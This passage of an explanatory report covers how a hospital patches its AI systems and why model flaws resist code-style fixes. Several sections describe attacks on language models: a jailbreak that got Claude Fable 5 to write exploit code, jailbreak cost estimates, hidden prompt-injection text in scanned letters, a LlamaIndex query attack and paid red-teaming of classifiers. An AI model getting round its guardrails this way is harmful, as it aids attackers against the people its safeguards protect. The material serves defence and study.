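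Greig's *Google* (2026) cites Google researchers who think attackers may be using AI to compare a patched program with the previous version and work out what the patch repaired. If so, publishing a fix also helps attackers find the flaw, and many organisations would be too slow to patch it before it was exploited. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) cites a survey in which the median time to repair a flaw fully was 43 days. About 200 of the flaws Garrity studied became known to be exploited within 31 days of publication.

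### Which flaws to fix first

Many organisations still rank flaws by a severity score out of 10, which mostly reflects how much damage an attack could do. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, argues that they also need to know whether attackers are using a flaw, whether they can reach the affected system and what the organisation would lose. The hospital can delay patching a flaw scored 9.8 in a program it never starts, but not one scored 6 that criminals are already using against hospitals.

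On 10 June CISA (2026) ordered US federal agencies to replace their fixed deadlines with a method based on four questions. As Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, sets them out, they ask:

- whether anyone outside the organisation's network can reach the affected system
- whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit
- whether an attacker could automate every step of the attack
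- whether the attack gives total or only partial control of the system.

CISA publishes its answers to the last three questions for every flaw, so an agency has to answer only the first for itself. Tenable explains the deadlines that follow from the answers. These are some of the 16 combinations:

| Reachable from outside | Known exploitation | Automatable | Control | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
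| Either | Yes | Either | Total | 3 days, and check for a break-in |
| Yes | No | Yes | Total | 3 days |
| No | Yes | No | Partial | 14 days |
| No | No | Yes | Partial | 60 days |
| No | No | No | Partial | Next major upgrade |

The order doesn't bind hospitals, but its method would suit one. In a first trial at a large agency, CISA found that only 1% of the flaws on the agency's systems needed a fix within three days and that over 60% could wait for the next upgrade. If the hospital's nightly script found 300 flaws across its AI systems and the same shares applied, staff would have three urgent fixes and could leave more than 180 for the next upgrade.

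SOCRadar's *CVE-2026-42208* lists LiteLLM's April flaw as exploited, automatable and giving attackers total control. It would therefore fall in the first row, with the urgent flaws, even on a clinical gateway with no internet connection. Under the older rules, federal agencies had until 11 May to deal with it, about two weeks after the first attack.

The four questions still leave gaps because CISA's catalogue is incomplete. CISA had listed only 12 of the 61 newly exploited flaws that VulnCheck saw attackers use against its decoy machines. Neither Langflow flaw was in the catalogue. The hospital should check a second list. VulnCheck offers a free one, though it also sells more detailed data and benefits from showing that the official catalogue is incomplete.

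The Exploit Prediction Scoring System can help with flaws that nobody is known to have exploited yet. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, runs the system, which estimates each day how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. There is little evidence behind its estimate for a new flaw in a little-known inference server, so a low score in the first day or two is unreliable.

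Published attack code is a less reliable sign of urgency than it used to be. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's reviewers had examined more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups by mid-August. AI-written fakes have become common for well-known flaws, and the usual reason for rejecting an entry was that it contained no attack code.

Finally, staff can check whether an attacker could reach the flawed code. LMDeploy's flaw was in the part that fetches images. A server that accepts only text, behind a proxy that removes image addresses, would not expose that part. In such cases staff should postpone the fix but not cancel it, because a later settings change could expose the code again. They should also record the reason for the delay, so that anyone who later turns on image support knows which patch to install first.

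### How long to wait before installing a release

The PHP fixes came out on 21 October, the same day as LiteLLM's malicious version 1.107.0. An administrator who installed every update immediately would have closed two critical holes but opened a much worse one. Waiting a week would have avoided the malware but left PHP exposed while attackers were already trying to exploit it.

LiteLLM alone shows the same conflict between avoiding malicious updates and patching flaws. After the March malware, a cautious hospital might have frozen its gateway at a clean 1.82 release, but every 1.82 release had the key-checking flaw that attackers began using in April.

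The hospital can compare the two risks by estimating the expected loss for each length of wait, that is, the cost of each kind of attack multiplied by its probability:

```
L(d) = p × M × e^(−d/t)  +  h × A × d
```

Here d is the number of days between a release and its installation. The first part is the risk from a malicious release, where p is the chance that the release is malicious, M is the cost of an infection, and t is the average number of days before someone discovers the malware. The term e^(−d/t) is the chance that nobody has discovered the malware by day d, which falls quickly at first and then more slowly. The second part is the risk from the flaw that the release repairs, where h is the chance per day that someone attacks the hospital through that flaw, and A is the cost of such an attack.

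Suppose either attack would expose the gateway's keys and cost the hospital €1 million. The hospital guesses that one gateway release in 500 is malicious and that discovery takes a day on average. Both attacks on LiteLLM were discovered within three hours, so assuming a day allows for better-hidden malware.

The daily risk of attack depends on the flaw. Garrity's figures imply that roughly 35,000 flaws were published in half a year and that about 200 became known as exploited within a month, which gives each flaw about a 1 in 5,500 chance per day of being used to attack anyone. The hospital might assume a daily risk of 1 in 100,000 for an ordinary flaw in a gateway that outsiders cannot reach, and 1 in 100 for a flaw that attackers are actively using. The last column adds a workaround, such as a setting or proxy rule, that stops 99% of those attacks.

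| Wait | Ordinary flaw | Flaw under attack | Under attack, with workaround |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €2,000 | €2,000 | €2,000 |
| 1 day | €746 | €10,700 | €836 |
| 3 days | €130 | €30,100 | €400 |
| 5 days | €63 | €50,000 | €513 |
| 7 days | €72 | €70,000 | €702 |
| 14 days | €140 | €140,000 | €1,400 |

The best wait is the point where another day would add as much risk from the flaw as it removed from possible malware. Setting the two rates equal gives:

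```
best wait = t × ln( (p × M) / (h × A × t) )
```

For the ordinary flaw, this comes to 5.3 days. Waiting a week costs only a few euros more and is easier to organise. When the result is zero or negative, the hospital should install the release immediately. With these numbers, that happens whenever the daily chance of an attack is higher than 1 in 500, the chance that the release is malicious.

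The hospital's rule could therefore be to install ordinary releases a week after they appear. The exception would be flaws that attackers are known to exploit, or could exploit automatically to take full control of a system they can reach. For these, staff should apply any workaround within hours. If they trust the workaround to stop nearly every attack, they can take up to three days to install the patch. If there is no workaround, they should install the patch the same day, after briefly testing it and comparing it with the project's public source code.

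A weak workaround justifies only a very short delay in patching. If it stopped only 90% of attacks, the best wait would be about 17 hours, and the expected loss would fall only from €2,000 to about €1,700. The workaround for LiteLLM's April flaw was to turn off error logs. For LMDeploy's, it was to have a proxy remove image addresses or to switch off image models.

All of these inputs are rough, and some affect the best wait more than others. If malicious releases were ten times rarer, or attacks on ordinary flaws ten times more frequent, the best wait would drop to three days. If malware stayed hidden for a week on average, it would rise to more than three weeks. That average is the hardest input to estimate, because nobody can count undiscovered malware. In 2024 the back door in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, went unnoticed for about five weeks, so a seven-day wait would not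 have kept it out.

Waiting a week also relies on someone else installing or examining the new release and finding any malware in it. If every organisation waited, discovery would take longer. Security companies do some of this work by scanning new packages as they appear. The hospital can help by running each release on its test gateway, which holds no patient data, during the week before it reaches the wards.

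When a project offers a security update in more than one release line, the hospital should take the release with the fewest other changes, because staff can compare it with the source code faster and it is less likely to break something. LiteLLM offered this choice after a later flaw, which could let outsiders reach management functions without logging in. It fixed the flaw in version 1.84.0, then added further protection to three release lines, so users did not have to move to the newest one to get it.

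### Checking for a break-in while patching

For the most urgent flaws, CISA wants agencies to look for an intruder as well as install the patch. The order of the work matters, because restarting a server erases its memory, where traces of an attack may exist. Inside Privacy summarises the recommended timetable, which starts when CISA adds a flaw to its catalogue:

| Time | Work |
|---|---|
| Within 2 hours | Decide whether the flaw needs this treatment, and set up a way to communicate that does not depend on the affected systems |
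| 2 to 24 hours | Copy the memory and other evidence, then patch |
| 6 to 24 hours | Contain affected systems without destroying evidence |
| 24 to 48 hours | Look for stolen data, misused accounts and movement to other machines |
| 48 to 72 hours | Write a report and decide what to do next |

A hospital with no IT staff working at night can't keep to this on its own. It could pay an outside response team to be on call, or allow whoever is on duty to disconnect a gateway until morning. If the clinical gateway is disconnected, doctors have to type their own letters for a night, which is tolerable if it keeps patient records away from an attacker.

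### Patching a GPU service without stopping it

A gateway restarts in seconds, but an inference server has to load many gigabytes of weights before it can draft a letter. Installing a new GPU driver is more disruptive because staff have to stop every program that uses the GPU. To keep drafting letters during these updates, the hospital needs a second server, such as the protected one it rents as a backup. Either server can handle the load alone, since the wards need only a few letters a minute at peak.

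Staff can then patch one server at a time:

1. Install the new version on the second server and have it draft several letters for invented patients. Checking that the program is running is not enough, because it may start before the model has finished loading.
2. Set the clinical gateway to send a tenth of new requests to that server, and compare its errors and response times with the first server's.
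3. Send all new requests there. The first server finishes the letters it has already started, which takes a few seconds.
4. Patch and restart the first server, repeat the test and return it to service.
5. Keep the old image for at least a few days so that staff can go back to it.

For the rented server, staff also have to publish the new attestation measurement before step 2.

A hospital with a single GPU can still replace the inference server by starting the new version beside the old one. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up about 16 gigabytes, so a large data-centre GPU has room for a second copy. vLLM normally reserves most of the GPU's memory, so administrators would have to lower that limit before starting the new version. Drivers and firmware cannot be replaced this way and need a planned interruption, preferably at night.

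Staff should update the Nvidia driver before the inference server. The server's container includes Nvidia libraries that need a minimum driver version, and newer libraries often don't work with an old driver. A new driver generally works with the older libraries already in the container.

An update to the inference server may slightly change the draft letters even though the weights stay the same, for example because the new version adds numbers in a different order. The test with invented patients should therefore check the text of the drafts as well as error messages.

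### Why code that handles model output is harder to repair

Staff can install a patch only after someone has written a good one. Writing a good patch is harder when the flaw is in code that acts on a model's output.

*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,888 flaws in 230 open-source AI components and selected 116 for closer study. In 41 of these, an attack works only if a language model takes part, usually by writing something that the program then runs or displays. In the other 75, the attack doesn't involve the model's behaviour. The LMDeploy flaw would belong to this larger group, because the server fetched the address before the model saw anything.

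The 41 flaws were more dangerous and took more work to repair. About half had the highest severity rating. The developers' own fixes changed a median of 43 lines of code, compared with 14 for the other group, although the typical fix in both groups affected a single file.

The researchers also asked 20 combinations of AI models and repair tools to fix the flaws. A repair counted only if it blocked every test attack and left the program's normal functions working.

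| | Model takes part in the attack | Model plays no part |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 41 | 75 |
| Median lines changed by developers | 43 | 14 |
| Average share repaired automatically | 25.8% | 36.6% |

One of the failed repairs was for LlamaIndex, software that connects models to data. LlamaIndex let a model write database queries and ran them directly, so an attacker could get the model to write a query containing the command "attach", which created files on the server. The AI tool's repair rejected any query containing that word, including harmless ones in which "attach" was part of a name. The developers instead set the database to block the action itself, however the query was worded.

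In another case, a chatbot displayed web code written by the model without making it safe first. The AI repair tool added a check to the usual route messages took to the screen but missed a second route. The developers' fix cleaned every message at the point of display. Ma and colleagues conclude that repair tools tend to filter the model's output, but that it is safer to check the output where it takes effect.

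Results varied widely between tools, which the averages do not show. The most successful combination, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, repaired 22 of the 41 flaws (54%) and 56% of the others, so it had almost no gap. Newer models would probably do better on both groups. Forty-one flaws are also too few to give precise rates. The difference in the size of the developers' fixes is more useful to the hospital, because it does not depend on which AI model someone uses.

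When a patch changes how the records application handles drafts, staff should allow more time for testing. They should try several versions of the attack, not only the one in the advisory, and check that ordinary letters still come through intact. If the hospital writes such code itself, it can follow LlamaIndex's developers and put the limit in the database, just as it restricts each record search to the current patient.

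### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires of software makers

The hospital depends on software makers to disclose and fix flaws. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, makes both a legal duty for companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU, wherever they are based. Its duties start on two dates.

| Start date | Duty of the maker |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Report flaws that attackers are exploiting, and severe security incidents, to the authorities and tell affected users |
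| 11 December 2027 | Meet the remaining requirements, including those on security updates |

A manufacturer that learns of an exploited flaw in its product has 24 hours to send an early warning to its national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. For a severe incident, such as a break-in at the system that builds the product, the first two deadlines are the same and the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification.

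These reports go to the authorities and are not public. The hospital benefits mainly from the separate duty to tell affected users about the flaw and what they can do about it. The reporting duties also cover products on sale before those duties began, including the records application the hospital uses today.

The rules on updates apply to products that come onto the market from December 2027, and to older ones that their makers substantially change after that date. Makers must repair flaws without delay and normally provide security updates free of charge. They must do so for at least five years, or for the product's expected period of use if that is shorter. Where technically possible, they must also separate security updates from new features, which would give the hospital the small, easily checked releases it needs when a fix is urgent.

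The Act also calls for products to install security updates automatically by default where suitable, with an option to postpone or opt out. For a gateway or an inference server, the hospital should normally opt out, because automatic installation would bypass both its tests and its waiting period. It then has to meet its own deadlines for urgent fixes.

Free software that nobody supplies commercially is outside the Act, and foundations that support open-source projects have lighter duties than companies. LiteLLM's maker sells an enterprise version, which probably brings at least that version under the full rules. A vendor that builds a free package into the records application must handle that package's flaws as part of its own product. But if the hospital downloads a free inference server itself, it may have no supplier with a duty to fix the server's flaws. Before choosing one, staff should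 check how many days the project's maintainers took to fix its last few serious flaws.

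## Why a flaw in a model cannot be fixed like a flaw in code

When LMDeploy's developers learned that their server would fetch an image from any address, they added the missing check and published a new version. Developers can't make a similar fix to a model that leaves allergies out of discharge letters, because no single weight controls which facts it includes.

### An overflow and a jailbreak

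Suppose the hospital's document reader, which turns scanned referral letters into text, contains these lines:

```
char surname[64];
strcpy(surname, input);
```

The first line reserves space for a surname of up to 63 characters and an end marker. The second copies whatever the letter contains, whatever its length. A 500-character surname would overwrite the memory next to the reserved space, and an attacker who chose the characters carefully might be able to run code on the machine. This is a buffer overflow, one of the oldest kinds of software flaw.

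Anthropic released its hosted model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, with guardrails to stop it from helping with cyberattacks. Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that got past these guardrails. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. After learning of the researchers' report, the US government put export controls on the model on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended it for all users until 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the repair.

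A tester could find the overflow by feeding the document reader millions of odd inputs until one crashed it. The crash would clearly be a fault, and the same input would normally crash the same version again. But people can disagree about whether a jailbreak matters. Anthropic called Amazon's finding borderline because it involved routine defensive work and every other model the company tested could write the same demonstration, but the government thought it serious enough to restrict the model. A jailbreak may also work on one attempt and fail on the next, because inference servers usually pick tokens partly at random.

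### Finding the cause and repairing it

A programmer can trace the crash to the line that copies the surname, but a model's answer comes from calculations with billions of weights, most of which also contribute to answers on unrelated subjects. Zingg and colleagues point out that there is no clear link between a model's weights and its behaviour, so finding a fault takes a detector built for that kind of fault. They add that this may hinder attackers, who can't be sure what effect their poisoned data will have.

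To repair the overflow, the programmer checks the length before copying:

```
if (strlen(input) > 63) reject(input);
else strcpy(surname, input);
```

A model's developer has no such line to correct. The developer can train the model a little more, to change its behavior or make it "unlearn" something, but Zingg and colleagues report that these light repairs are unreliable and sometimes only hide the fault better. For example, a model might learn to include the allergy in every test that staff know about and still leave it out when the notes use different wording.

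Zingg and colleagues conclude that a developer can be certain a particular flaw is gone only by retraining the model from scratch. Retraining costs too much to repeat for every flaw discovered, and it works only if the developer has also removed whatever caused the flaw from the training data. Even then, the new model could produce other unsafe text, because it generates sentences that nobody wrote or checked beforehand.

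The repair Anthropic describes was to a guardrail. The company trained a better classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, an older model answers instead.

### Checking that the repair works

The programmer can reason about every possible surname at once, because a surname of at most 63 characters fits and the program rejects any longer one. Tests with 63 and 64 characters would confirm that the check works as written.

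Anthropic could only try many prompts and count the failures. It reports that the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. If the rate were exactly 99% and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99^100 = 0.63). Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic says the few answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker needs. But the 99% figure covers only one technique, and another could succeed much more often.

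The classifier also blocks more harmless requests than before, particularly during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic set it to block some requests that are probably safe so that fewer dangerous ones get through. The length check doesn't have this drawback, because it rejects only surnames that would not fit.

### Getting the fix to every copy

Anthropic runs Fable 5 itself, so it could protect every user with one change. In this respect, hosted models are easier to update than most software, because customers have nothing to install.

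Downloaded models are much harder to fix. According to Zingg and colleagues, there is no established way to send a fix to copies already in use. Some copies run offline, and their owners may never hear of an update. Others have been fine-tuned, so the fix may not work on them or may break something. If Example AI published a repaired release 3 of Example-8B, the hospital could not safely combine it with the adapter the hospital had trained for release 2, and would first have to train and test a new one. A vendor that had built its own product on release 2 would have to do the same, and the hospital might not know that the product contained the model.

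The people a flaw harms may also have no control over the model. A hospital that patches an overflow bug protects its own machines and leaves attackers fewer targets. But someone who wants a jailbroken model's help to make a weapon will keep the flawed version, so other users' updates don't protect the victims, who may never have used the model. The developer cannot recall weights that people have downloaded, and anyone who runs the weights can leave out the guardrails. Zingg and colleagues therefore want developers to test a model before release on the assumption that attackers will tamper with it.

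The discharge-letter model is an easier case. A patient whose allergy is missing from a letter doesn't run the model either, but the hospital does, and it has strong reason to replace a faulty version.

### The proof that guardrails cannot stop everything

Because weights are so hard to repair, a developer might add guardrails to block jailbreaks instead. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) argues that no set of guardrails can block every jailbreak. Apostol Vassilev works at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government body, and *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the proof in May 2026. The proof adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement in mathematics.

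The proof treats all the guardrails together as a "checker", a program that accepts a statement only if the statement is true and the checker can verify a proof of it. A policy determines which prompts are unacceptable. In the main version, prompts can be any length and the system has unlimited computing power. The argument then runs as follows:

1. There are infinitely many unacceptable prompts. If there were a longest one, an attacker could make a longer one by putting a harmless request about the weather in front of it and telling the model to ignore that part.
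2. Consider the statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than a million bits". There are only finitely many programs of a million bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement must therefore be true of infinitely many unacceptable prompts.
3. Now imagine a program that works through all unacceptable prompts and all possible proofs. It outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of that statement.
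4. This program is short. If its fixed part took 5,000 bits, it would need only about 20 more to store the number one million.
5. If the program ever output a prompt, 5,020 bits would have been enough to produce something that supposedly needs more than a million. That is a contradiction, so the program never finds a prompt. The checker therefore cannot verify the statement for any of these prompts, even though it is true of infinitely many.

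Vassilev concludes from this that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy. The five steps are not enough to support that conclusion, because the statement the checker cannot verify is about the length of programs, not harm. A guardrail can block a prompt without knowing the shortest program that would output it. For example, a guardrail that blocked every prompt would stop all the harmful ones, though it would also make the model useless.

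An informal argument about language connects the theorem to jailbreaks. A request to explain how people break the encryption that banks use could come from a historian, a student or a thief, and Vassilev argues that a finite set of rules cannot settle every such case. Attackers can add to the ambiguity with poetry, role play or a slow build-up over several messages. The argument is persuasive, and Anthropic also thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks. But the evidence for that view comes more from how language works and how often guardrails have failed than from the theorem.

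Vassilev also gives a version for real models, which accept prompts only up to a certain length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so checking them all is possible in principle but not in practice. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible prompts of just 100 tokens.

### How much the remaining attacks cost

The proof doesn't show how many dangerous prompts get through or how hard they are to find, and it gives attackers no method for finding them. Those questions matter more to a deployer than whether a perfect guardrail can exist. The safety organisation FAR.AI estimated what it would cost to jailbreak four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Its results appear in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from July:

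| Model | Estimated cost of a reliable jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | Under $300, and $24 in its weakest area |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found below $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found below $14,000 |

Vassilev's theorem applies equally to all four, so it cannot explain a difference this large. Developers evidently have a lot of control over how expensive an attack is, and Vassilev says in NIST's announcement of the proof that the goal is to make attacks cost more than attackers can afford. The recommended method is to keep searching for new jailbreaks, update the guardrails after each one is found, and plan to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. A hospital can do this planning itself, but it will rarely have the staff to search constantly for jailbreaks.

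### The case for treating models as software

In their 2024 guide, NSA and its partners start from the opposite position, that "models are software" and can have vulnerabilities like any other software. Much of their advice does carry over, such as keeping a protected copy and a hash of every release and testing a model after any change. But under "Update and patch regularly", their only instruction is to run a full evaluation when moving to a new or different version of the model, which doesn't explain how to correct a flaw in an existing one.

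*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) acknowledges that researchers have not settled whether AI flaws need separate treatment. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that jailbreaks are entering the same cycle as software flaws, in which organisations accept that new ones will keep appearing and build a routine for finding, ranking and dealing with them. Some small corrections to a model's weights are also possible. Zingg and colleagues cite editing methods that can add a corrected fact within minutes.

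The Fable 5 repair also supports this view. Anthropic had its new classifier ready within 18 days of the government's order, while the survey that Tenable cited found that the median time to fully repair a software flaw was 43 days. The comparison somewhat favors Anthropic, because it had an important product offline and no customers had to install anything.

Patches to code can also fail. In the study by Ma and colleagues, an AI-written repair closed one route to the screen but missed another. A programmer who learns about the second route can still find it in the code and close it. When a repair to a model fails, the developer learns that some other wording gets past the repair, but usually not why.

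The hospital can therefore manage model flaws much as it manages software flaws, with an inventory, priorities, tests and a rollback plan, but it can't assume that a precise fix will become available.

### Why most model flaws get no CVE number

The hospital's nightly script finds software flaws by matching CVE entries against the inventory. It will miss most model flaws, because they rarely get a CVE number.

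Nvidia's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* defends this practice. It proposes that a model should get a CVE number only if it failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security guarantee, and if the problem is specific enough to that model for a number to help users find and fix it. Jailbreaks usually fail the second test, because almost every model is open to them. Nvidia compares them to attacks on a database through a badly written application, where the application is at fault for passing on the attacker's commands. It allows one possible exception for deliberately poisoned weights, since users can identify and remove the exact file.

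Nvidia publishes models, so it has an interest in the answer. But the AI working group that reports to the CVE Board (2025) took a similar view in October 2025. The group had drafted a guide to when AI flaws should get CVE numbers, and it emphasised that most problems arise in applications rather than in models.

Tracking flaws by version number works well for applications. A CVE entry reproduced in GCVE's *CWE 1427* describes a prompt injection in GitLab, a code management product, that could let an attacker read private entries in a project. The entry lists the affected versions, starting with 16.0, and shows that 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2 are fixed. A script can match those numbers, and an administrator can install the update. Models have no equivalent version number after which they are no longer open to jailbreaks.

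OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks, invented facts and other model behaviour from its CVE policy. It generally doesn't assign CVE numbers to flaws on its own servers either, because customers have nothing to install. If the hospital's office assistant ran on an OpenAI model, the nightly script would probably never report a flaw in that model. A newer trial, the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, won't change this, because it lets AI companies assign numbers to flaws that their models find in other people's software.

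### Where to report a model flaw

Someone who finds a flaw in a model may have nowhere to report it. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* examined the policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws. Only 17% made clear which AI problems they would accept reports about. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave writes that developers do listen to reports but dispute their severity, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee any action. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these companies, so an unknown researcher or a hospital can hardly expect better treatment.

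Where reporting channels exist, they differ widely. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems and found forms with between seven and 53 fields. Most asked only for the model's name or left the details to a free-text box, although developers also need to know the version and how the person accessed the model. Recipients rarely pass reports on, so someone who finds a jailbreak that works on five companies' models has to report it five times.

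Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and built a single form to solve this. It has six required fields, shows further questions only when relevant, and can send one machine-readable report to several developers, coordinators and public databases. They had a demonstration version online when they published, but that does not show whether recipients will act on the reports any faster.

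There is no agreed measure of severity either. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, from CJS-0 to CJS-4, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Assessors score how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. They can raise the total if no repair is likely soon, because some model flaws last a long time. The score also depends on the date. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that got a model to find the Log4Shell flaw would have been serious in December 2021, assuming no other tool or model could find it then, but would score zero now that every scanner detects it.

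Resilient Cyber objects that a scale run by the companies it assesses will struggle to gain credibility. It also objects that the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent with access to important systems than in a customer service chatbot. OWASP is developing a broader scoring system for AI flaws. None of this work would help the hospital rank a missing allergy, which could kill a patient even though it is no use to a hacker.

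The hospital should therefore keep its own numbered list of model faults and link each one to the inventory. An entry might look like this, with invented values:

```
Fault:            LF-014, 2 December 2026
Model:            Example-8B, release 2 (7c1e...a904)
Adapter:          letters-adapter 3.1 (e05b...41d7)
Server image:     b3d8...77f0
Input:            Invented patient 212, full prompt saved
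Result:           Penicillin allergy missing in 7 of 50 drafts
Without adapter:  Missing in 6 of 50 drafts
Reported to:      Example AI, 3 December 2026
```

The number of drafts matters because a single test could easily miss a fault that appears in 14% of them. The similar result without the adapter suggests that the fault lies in the downloaded model, so the hospital should report it to Example AI. Because the patient is invented, staff can send the whole prompt without disclosing anyone's records.

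### Sorting the hospital's faults

Before choosing a repair, staff need to find which part of the system caused the fault, starting with the saved prompt. If it already contains the wrong patient's results, the records application put them there, and no change to the model will help. If the prompt is correct, staff can restore the approved template and settings and run the prompt again. A fault that remains probably comes from the weights, and running the model without the adapter helps to show whether the fault is in the adapter or the base model.

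Some faults need two changes, such as a guardrail to limit harm while the hospital looks for a better model. The table lists the change that addresses the cause or, if the cause cannot be removed, the change that most directly reduces the risk.

| Fault | What must change | What the hospital does |
|---|---|---|
| A long surname crashes the document reader | Code | Installs the maker's new version |
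| Hidden text in a scan gets another patient's results into the prompt | Code | Has the application run each search with the doctor's permissions, for the current patient only |
| A ward computer can reach the inference server directly | Configuration | Corrects the firewall rule |
| An altered chat template adds an instruction to every prompt | Configuration | Restores the signed template and finds out who changed it |
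| Hidden text in a scan changes the current patient's letter | Guardrail | Filters scans for instructions and keeps the doctor's review, since no complete repair exists |
| A user jailbreaks the office assistant | Guardrail | Reports it to the provider, which updates its classifier |
| Drafts repeat details from old letters | Weights | Withdraws the adapter and trains another on cleaned letters |
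| The model confuses two medicines with similar names | Weights | Checks every medicine against the record until a better model passes the tests |
| The model leaves out an allergy when a certain phrase appears | Weights | Stops using the model and chooses another |

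## Ways to repair a model and how well they work

A faulty model has no line of code to correct, so its maintainers can either add controls around it or change its weights without knowing exactly which ones cause the fault. The table lists the main repairs, roughly from fastest to slowest. The times are rough estimates for a team that already has the tools, and exclude testing before release.

| Repair | Access needed | Time | Usual failure |
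|---|---|---|---|
| Changed instructions | System prompt | Minutes to hours | The model overlooks the instruction, or other text overrides it |
| Input and output classifiers | The text going in and out | Hours for a simple rule, weeks for a new classifier | New attacks get through, and harmless requests get blocked |
| Learned prefix | Weights, and a server that accepts the prefix | A day or two | A later patch undoes an earlier one |
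| Steering of activations | The model's calculations as it runs | A day or two | The model refuses harmless requests |
| Editing or unlearning | Weights | Minutes to days | The old behaviour returns |
| Fine-tuning | Weights and good examples | Hours to days | The model learns the examples but keeps the cause |
| Retraining or replacement | Training data and many accelerators, or another model | Months to retrain, weeks to replace | The new model has faults of its own |

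The hospital can try any of these on its downloaded model except retraining, which it could not afford. On the hosted model it can change only its own instructions and filters.

### Changed instructions

The quickest repair is to add a sentence to the system prompt. It takes effect with the next request, but the weights stay the same, so the fault returns if anyone removes the sentence.

OpenAI used this repair in 2026 for a mostly harmless fault. From GPT-5.1 onwards, its models mentioned goblins and similar creatures more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, because its training had rewarded metaphors about creatures. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, and the habit then spread to responses that did not use the personality.

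OpenAI's lasting repair was to remove the reward and filter the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before staff found the cause, so they added an instruction to Codex, the company's coding tool, as a stopgap. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction appeared twice in the prompt and barred the model from mentioning goblins, pigeons and several other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction, for users who wanted the goblin references back.

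Instructions are much weaker against people who try to get around them. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) added a one-line safety instruction to three open-weight models that they had first trained to be too compliant. Across 320 harmful requests per model, the share that got an unsafe answer fell from 68% to 28% in the best case, but only from 70% to 57% in the worst. When the researchers used jailbreaks, every attack succeeded with or without the instruction.

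The likely reason, suggested by *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026), is that most defences of this kind rely on the model to keep following the added instruction while it reads the attacker's text.

### Input and output classifiers

A classifier is separate from the model, so it can still work when a jailbreak succeeds against the model. No finite set of guardrails is likely to stop every jailbreak, but a good classifier can make it much harder for attackers to find one that works.

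*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent results. The researchers, at Anthropic, paid people to attack successive versions of the classifiers that guard Claude models against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The attackers tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

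| Version | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads the request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 |
| Cheap first check, with a better classifier for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

The first version failed against attacks in which neither the request nor the answer looked harmful on its own. The second version read them together, which roughly halved the rate of vulnerabilities, although two cases are too few for a precise figure. It also used about 50% more computing than the first. The third version reduced the second's computing by a factor of 5.4, partly because only about a tenth of requests reached the compute-heavy second check.

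The final version also uses a probe, a very small classifier that reads the model's intermediate results. The model computes these anyway, so the probe adds almost no computing. The whole system needs less than a fortieth of the computing of the second version. People spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it without finding a single method that got detailed answers to all eight questions. In a trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of requests, compared with 0.38% for an earlier published system.

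No paid attacker found a method that worked on all eight questions for the third version of the classifiers either, but experts outside the programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools. Attacks can also make the model's answers worse. One method of disguising requests cut Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74% to 32%, and another cut it to 49%. Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find methods that reduce the score less.

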